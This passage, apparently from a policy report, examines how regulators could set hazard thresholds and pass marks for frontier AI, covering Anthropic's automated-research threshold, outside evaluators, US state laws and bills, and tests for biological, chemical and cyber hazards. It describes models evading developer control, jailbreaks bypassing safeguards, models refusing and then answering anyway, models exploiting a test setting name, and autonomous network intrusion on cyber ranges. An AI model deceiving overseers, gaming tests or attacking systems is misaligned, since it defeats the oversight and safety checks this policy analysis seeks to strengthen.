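|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The company is confident that the true figure is at least 2 | Lower bound of 1.5 | No |
| The company cannot rule out 2 | Upper bound of 2.8 | Yes |
| The best estimate is at least 2 when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 | No |
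| The company expects a doubling | Its own forecast | Yes, from November 10 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

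*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but not on this project. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public said at the time that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended version on November 10 declared it met, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what Anthropic had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model does not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's general direction.

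The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the automated research threshold, and Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. It is unclear whether this duty applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. The same definition determines when Anthropic would delay development because it has a clear lead over its competitors.

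### What a regulator could have demanded

A regulator could have started by specifying the index, the models to include and the baseline period before anyone saw the results. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, so a company that chooses its method afterwards can get a result above or below 2. The regulator should also have asked for a range instead of a verdict. If Anthropic had published an interval in August, readers would have seen the uncertainty that it disclosed only in the private version.

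The evidence has to include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only on a chart that includes Anthropic's internal models. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would therefore miss much of the evidence. It could also miss the hazard, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being sold.

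The regulator would then have to find out how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Records of computing power and staff numbers can help rule out other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the change. Output counts are less useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A better test would be to assign research tasks at random to staff with and without the latest model and measure how long the tasks take.

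Even a good experiment of this kind would not answer the question directly, because faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor. Cotra uses a simple model in which new methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, the rate of finding new methods grows with the square root of labour, so doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests that doubling overall progress might now take ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. A trial could therefore find researchers working ten times faster while an index showed a factor of only 1.9, so the regulator would have to say in advance how to convert one into the other.

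A regulator could also have required forecasts. An index shows a doubling only after months of faster progress, which may be too late to prepare, so Anthropic was right to include expected acceleration in its threshold. But an expectation is hard to check unless the company has written down what it expects, for which measure and by when. Anthropic has made forecasts for a future model, which METR's reviewers saw. The company could file these with the regulator, which would compare them with the results and give less weight to a company's forecasts if they were repeatedly too low.

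None of these demands would produce a permanent test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". The regulator would need the power to replace the index, and would have to run the old and new versions together for a while so that the company could not use the switch to hide a jump.

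The most suitable rule for the burden of proof is probably to count the threshold as met when the company cannot rule out a doubling. This rule will produce false alarms, since a small or noisy dataset gives a wide interval. False alarms are acceptable for an early warning that mainly leads to more monitoring and outside review. They would do much more harm if the consequence were a ban on further development, and the regulator might then reasonably ask for stronger proof.

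### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The public could not check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the review for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation.

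Other reviewers had worked under tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI also made agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and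 publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement, and if they find a serious problem, their main tool is a report that the company can partly redact.

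Still, access allowed METR to question a claim that the public could not check. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, though nobody outside the company can say whether METR's report caused the change. A regulator could keep the arrangement and remove its main weakness. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rivals might learn from the evidence, but that is no reason to withhold it from a government office that keeps it confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see everything.

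### Who should set the threshold

Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between April and July 2026, while Europe's standards bodies were more than a year past their first deadline for high-risk AI systems.

Companies also learn things about testing that outsiders would struggle to anticipate. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The policy also required a fixed safety margin between a model's abilities and the threshold, but Anthropic later decided that the science could not support one. If a law had contained these rules, developers might still be following them.

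As with the Code of Practice, this supports flexible tests more than it supports letting a company choose how much danger to accept. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant threats did not depend on theft by insiders. That may be correct, but Anthropic decided the question just before it had to meet the standard.

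A larger change followed in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version replaced this commitment with a promise to delay in certain situations, such as when Anthropic clearly leads the field or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic justified the change by saying that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a similar provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

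Some revisions made frameworks stronger. Google added a hazard and raised its security standard. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. But Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used that power for the August report when it came out.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable for a single company, and it is also a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, because a developer loses much less by stopping to add safeguards when its rivals must meet the same threshold. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment,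 so those third parties would need their own standard.

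## What American laws and American and British proposals ask developers to show

No American law yet lists AI hazards and names the evidence required for each. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company picks its own tests and decides what result is good enough. Bills in Massachusetts and Congress would add outside evaluators, and some would let the government block a model. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models but published no criteria for doing so.

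| Measure | Hazards it names | Evidence it demands | Who sets the pass mark | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; escape from control | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Much the same | The developer | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
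| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risks, including escape from control | A published framework and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | The developer | A report that the company broke its own framework |
| Massachusetts Senate bill, still in negotiation | Each type of catastrophic risk, plus automated AI research | Regular risk reports and independent evaluations | Nobody | Published criticism, with no power to halt development |
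| FRONTIER Act, in the US House | Catastrophic risks | A published framework and, for the very largest developers, checks by licensed verifiers | The developer, within any minimum requirements from the Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, shown to lawmakers | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; escape from control | Periodic independent evaluations | A federal judge, applying a general standard | A court order suspending the model |

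### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most powerful models, in 2024 and then convened a working group to design a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

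The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
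- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list is narrower than it looks. An attack on a hospital network seems to fall outside it if a criminal directs the model step by step, because a human is supervising. The list also omits mass manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice includes. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion but might not count as a single incident. The law also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, so a developer may need to compare its model's answers with those from a search engine or a textbook.

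A bigger problem for a hazard table based on this definition is that it counts deaths, which no test of a model can measure. Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by deciding that ten minutes of emergency lighting was enough, but nobody has made an equivalent decision for SB 53. The law also gives no figure for likelihood. Suppose a developer estimates that its model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. That death toll is 20 times the law's threshold, but the developer has to judge whether half a percentage point is "material".

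### What California makes developers publish

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines dangerous capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to use any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

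The law doesn't require any particular test or a good result. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in this group. Failing to follow the framework counts as a violation, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It is much easier to tell whether a developer has broken a promise to withhold any model scoring above 20% on a virology test than a promise to do "appropriate testing."

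*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Because AI changes so fast, lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify their claims.

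SB 53 is weaker on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 does protect safety staff who report serious dangers, and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company therefore takes a legal risk if its public assessment is much more optimistic than its private one.

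### Which incidents developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that Illinois also chose 72 hours, with 24 hours for imminent danger.

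SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. A company must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It must also report harm on a catastrophic scale, and any case in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not have to be reported.

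The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July would probably not qualify unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way. Near misses can reveal what a list of hazards has left out before serious harm occurs, but California's definition excludes many of them. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries each year of the incidents it has reviewed.

### New York dropped its audits and Illinois kept them

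New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). As in California, large developers must write, publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York law exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The attorney general enforces the law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says private citizens cannot sue under it.

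An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* required outside audits. The final version does not, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* attributes the change to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. However, the law has a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to add detail later.

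Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, while several technology trade groups argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards.

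The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the trade groups' argument weak, and it is weak as an objection to this kind of audit. An auditor mainly needs the company's framework and test records to check whether it ran the tests it promised. The argument would be much stronger if the auditor had to decide whether the tests were good enough.

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, likens the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. The comparison is too generous, because a car inspector applies the same rules to every car, whereas the Illinois auditor is closer to a mechanic who confirms that owners followed their own maintenance schedules.

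CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. Lawmakers can agree on this requirement without agreeing on how much danger is acceptable.

### Independent evaluators in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate wants outsiders to judge the danger itself. On July 24 it passed an economic development bill whose Section 164 deals with frontier AI. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment from the day before, sets out a detailed scheme for this outside judgment.

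A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. It would cover each type of catastrophic risk from the models the developer has released and from any much more capable models it uses internally. The report would have to contain enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the risk.

Independent evaluators would assess each type of risk themselves at least every 120 days. They would have access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a report stating whether they disagreed with the developer. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to review its claims about automated research, but this scheme would require every large developer to undergo a similar review.

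The amendment still sets no pass mark, so a developer could call the biological risk low, an evaluator could call it high, and both would have complied. Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The developer would also normally choose and pay the evaluator. Payment could not depend on the result, but a harsh evaluator might not get hired again. To reduce this problem, the amendment would have the attorney general set qualification standards and, if the legislature provides money, arrange public or pooled funding.

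Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people, and Fowler compares them to taking an engine apart and putting it back together. The burden could be considerable, but the amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. A company could sell a dangerous model for months before an evaluator reported on it. Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed even an annual audit in an earlier Massachusetts bill.

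The proposal may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed its version 148–2 without any provisions on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. If they do not finish by January 5, 2027, the whole bill fails.

### Bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23. The original version, which went to two committees, would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the very largest to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

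The original bill would also have directed a Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements for these frameworks. Those requirements could have included a real pass mark, such as a level of biological ability above which no company may release a model without specified safeguards. But Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

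Two other proposals would give the government more control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, making it the closest of the three to the FDA's system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

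A power to block models can work even if the statute sets no passing score. The special controls for IDx-DR set none, but the next company could still see from them what evidence to prepare. If an AI regulator blocked models without publishing that much detail, developers would not know what evidence it expected.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in the autumn, would limit this power. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government act against a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

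Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. After finishing an assessment, they would have 72 hours to tell the department about any such risk. Officials could then go to federal court for an order that temporarily stops the company from releasing the model or anyone from using it. Critics object to letting technology companies choose an acceptable number of deaths, although California law already uses a figure of 50 deaths.

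The word "imminent" is more troubling, because a model that could guide an amateur through six months of work on a pathogen is dangerous even if nobody has started. A judge might reasonably find that no attack was imminent, and the government would then have to wait until someone was planning one. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, possibly including the Massachusetts scheme that Anthropic has praised.

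### Britain's preference for international principles

British ministers have prioritized an international agreement over a domestic law. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

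Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham has stressed loss of human control more than any other hazard. Countries could agree to prevent it and still disagree completely about what a developer must show before releasing a model.

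### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order on voluntary early access, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied anywhere in the world, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

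The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With these bypassed, the models could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On June 26 a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but made no exemptions for Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

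The government relied on a law about technologies essential to national security and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers this use of export controls unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously treated remote access to software as outside export controls, and a bill before Congress would explicitly give the department the power to control it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the directive.

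The episode amounted to failing a test that had not been published. The hazard was fairly clear, but nobody outside the government knew how much hacking ability was too much or how hard the safeguards had to be to bypass. The voluntary framework has not cleared this up. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) found that the government was still keeping the framework secret in early November.

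### Whether published tests would restrain the government

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as an export control, in a category it uses for newly controlled items. Developers would then know which thresholds concern the government and could test for them before release. A court could also check whether officials had treated competing companies alike. Published tests would protect the public too, because an official who wanted to favour a company would find it harder to ignore a bad result.

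The usual reply is that any such test would soon be out of date. Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws like the California measure passed in early September become outdated almost immediately. That measure creates a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test models before release. He adds that frontier models are now so vast that people need other AI models to analyse them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used AI worth about $400,000.

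Tests go out of date quickly, but how much this matters depends on what they measure. If a rule required special safeguards for any model that could solve eight-hour hacking challenges, it would soon apply to every new frontier model. Officials might then grant exceptions case by case, which would restore much of their discretion. A test that used a fixed set of jailbreaks would instead let unsafe models pass, because developers would block those attacks while criminals invented new ones.

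Outsiders can at least notice when a published test has stopped working, which nobody could do with the standard Commerce applied in June. An expiry date would push officials to replace old tests. The government would still need an emergency power for dangers that no test covers, but it could be required to tell the company in writing what it must fix to get its model back on the market.

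## What could be tested today for four listed hazards

Published tests for frontier models would need a harm scenario, a test and a pass mark for each hazard. The EU's Code of Practice already lists four hazards: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Researchers produced enough results in 2026 to try specifying the scenario, test and pass mark for each, at least for models like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. This can be done reasonably well for cyber offence, less well for biological and chemical weapons, and badly for manipulation and loss of control.

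For weapons and cyber offence, a regulator needs one test of whether a model has the dangerous ability and, if it does, a second test of its safeguards.

### What models know about dangerous biology

The usual scenario for biological weapons is a person with a little scientific training who tries to make a known pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for such a person. The company therefore tests whether its models can work out why an experiment went wrong, and compares their scores with scientists' scores.

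| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for hands-on knowledge comes from the experts' most common answer to each question. The other thresholds are roughly the scores that only one expert in five exceeded. The virology questions are hard even for specialists; the 36 virologists who tried them averaged 22.1%.

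The last column matters because Astra refuses to answer some questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. On the hands-on knowledge test, Astra exceeds the threshold only when refusals count as correct. A rule would have to specify how to score refusals. It could also require the developer to submit a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI already uses such a version for some of its tests.

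Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI applies its "High" safeguards for biology as a precaution. But OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be too easy to keep. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 in April. The model scored 52% on the virology test, higher than any human expert who had taken it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. A Google model had already outscored the experts. A pass mark based on expert scores can still determine which models need safeguards, but every leading model will soon reach it.

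OpenAI has also drafted harder tests for its "Critical" level, which covers models that could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. The tests use unpublished laboratory data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction and the threshold is 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI admits that setting these thresholds is difficult. For three of them it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, which is a weak basis for a legal limit.

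Even a carefully designed test can give away its answers. In an older test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. A setting in the test software had a name containing "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from it that only one protein worked.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

A knowledge test measures the model, but the harm depends on what a person can do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to complete tasks resembling the steps for making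 a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It also cites a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence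 about what a novice could do with Astra.

The trial was also too small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. These models would pass if a rule only tested for a statistically significant increase, but fail if it required the developer to rule out a doubling.

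I think the second rule is better, because under the first a developer benefits from running a small study. But the second requires expensive trials. If AI made no difference and about 6.6% of people succeeded either way, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is six times the size of this one, and the models would be out of date before the results came in. It would make more sense for a public body to run such a trial every year or two and check whether the cheaper knowledge tests predict its results. If they do, developers could rely on them for each release.

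### A pass mark fixed before the study

Amazon has come close to completing one row of a hazard table. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others started with the search engine and used the model to improve their plans on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

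The researchers decided beforehand that "material uplift" would mean a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one grade, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. On a scale for the chance of success, for example, the increase would have to be at least 10 percentage points.

Only radiological weapons met this rule. Amazon added training and filters aimed at the problem, repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The company had therefore set a threshold for a named scenario, then changed and retested a model that exceeded it, all before a broad release.

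The rule is too lenient, though. A model that greatly helped people write a plan from scratch would pass if it could not also improve an existing one. This could realistically happen, since the study found at least one domain where the two effects went in opposite directions. A regulator should require safeguards if either effect is large enough.

The result also depends on the measure. Gupta and colleagues separately asked whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and set the threshold at 10% of the sample. The figure was 19% for biological weapons and 69% for chemical ones, so by this measure all four domains would have needed attention. Neither measure shows whether the plans would have worked, because testing them would have been unethical. The laboratory trial suggests that novices can get stuck even with good instructions.

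*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares a new model with one already available. Beam's developer, Reflection, ran a small trial to test whether the model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The trial had no laboratory component and too few participants for statistically significant results.

A relative pass mark is attractive because a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere, but it allows the danger to grow in small steps. If each generation could be 10% more helpful to an attacker than the last, then after five generations a model could be about 61% more helpful than the starting point. To prevent this, a regulator would need to compare every new model with the same old one or add an absolute limit.

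### A draft entry for biological and chemical weapons

The most workable rule today would presume that a model is dangerous if it matches the 80th percentile of experts on a virology test that the developer has not seen, with refusals counted as correct. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards hold. A developer could rebut the presumption with a large enough laboratory trial, but few would find that worthwhile.

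Graders testing the safeguards should judge whether the whole response would help an attacker, rather than only count refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, responses sometimes included a statement that the model could not help, followed by much of the answer, for instance a list of suitable tools for a "benign" version of the same task. In other cases, the model refused and then completed part or all of the work. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and the developer's filters were off, so its results are not a test of the finished product.

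A pass mark for the safeguards could require that skilled attackers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. METR's template specifies thousands of hours. Either number is defensible as a minimum effort, but nobody knows how it relates to the persistence of a real terrorist. The entry fails at this step because the regulator can define the harm and measure the model's knowledge but has to guess how much knowledge and how much resistance to attack matter in practice.

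Testing is even weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for both kinds of weapon. Amazon's results are a reason to test the two separately, since its model performed as an expert-level instructor much more often for chemical weapons than for biological ones.

### How two models beat the hardest simulated network

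In the cyber offence scenario, someone gives a model a general goal and leaves it to break into a well-protected network by itself. A tester can let the model attempt this attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs such tests on simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's ranges, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in. The Institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the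 Institute used it, according to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models went beyond known techniques, testing their own ideas about the network and building tools as they went. The Institute had not seen this on its ranges before. It thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which can apply to a model that, given a high-level goal, carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

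### What the test conditions mean for a pass mark

The Institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This is the right way to test ability, because someone who stole the model would not face OpenAI's filters. But the result cannot show whether a customer could do the same with the public version. Regulators who banned a model on this evidence alone would be ignoring the safeguards, but they would miss the danger of theft if they required tests of only the public version.

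The network also had no team watching for intruders, only automated security controls, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection or caused lasting damage. A model that cannot get through an unwatched network is unlikely to get through a watched one, but a model that succeeds might still be stopped by defenders. Testing on an unwatched network is good enough for a rule that leads to stronger safeguards, but a regulator should also want results against active defenders before taking a model off the market.

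The setup error would cause the most trouble in a legal test. A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended, although they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The runs therefore tested how well the models could move through the network, and gave much less evidence about whether they could get in from outside. If the law had set its pass mark for attacks from outside, all 23 successful runs could have been challenged.

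The result still matters despite the error, because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately, and a rule should give each its own mark. The rule should also set a budget for each run, because a developer that chose the budget could influence the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

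### A draft entry for cyber offence

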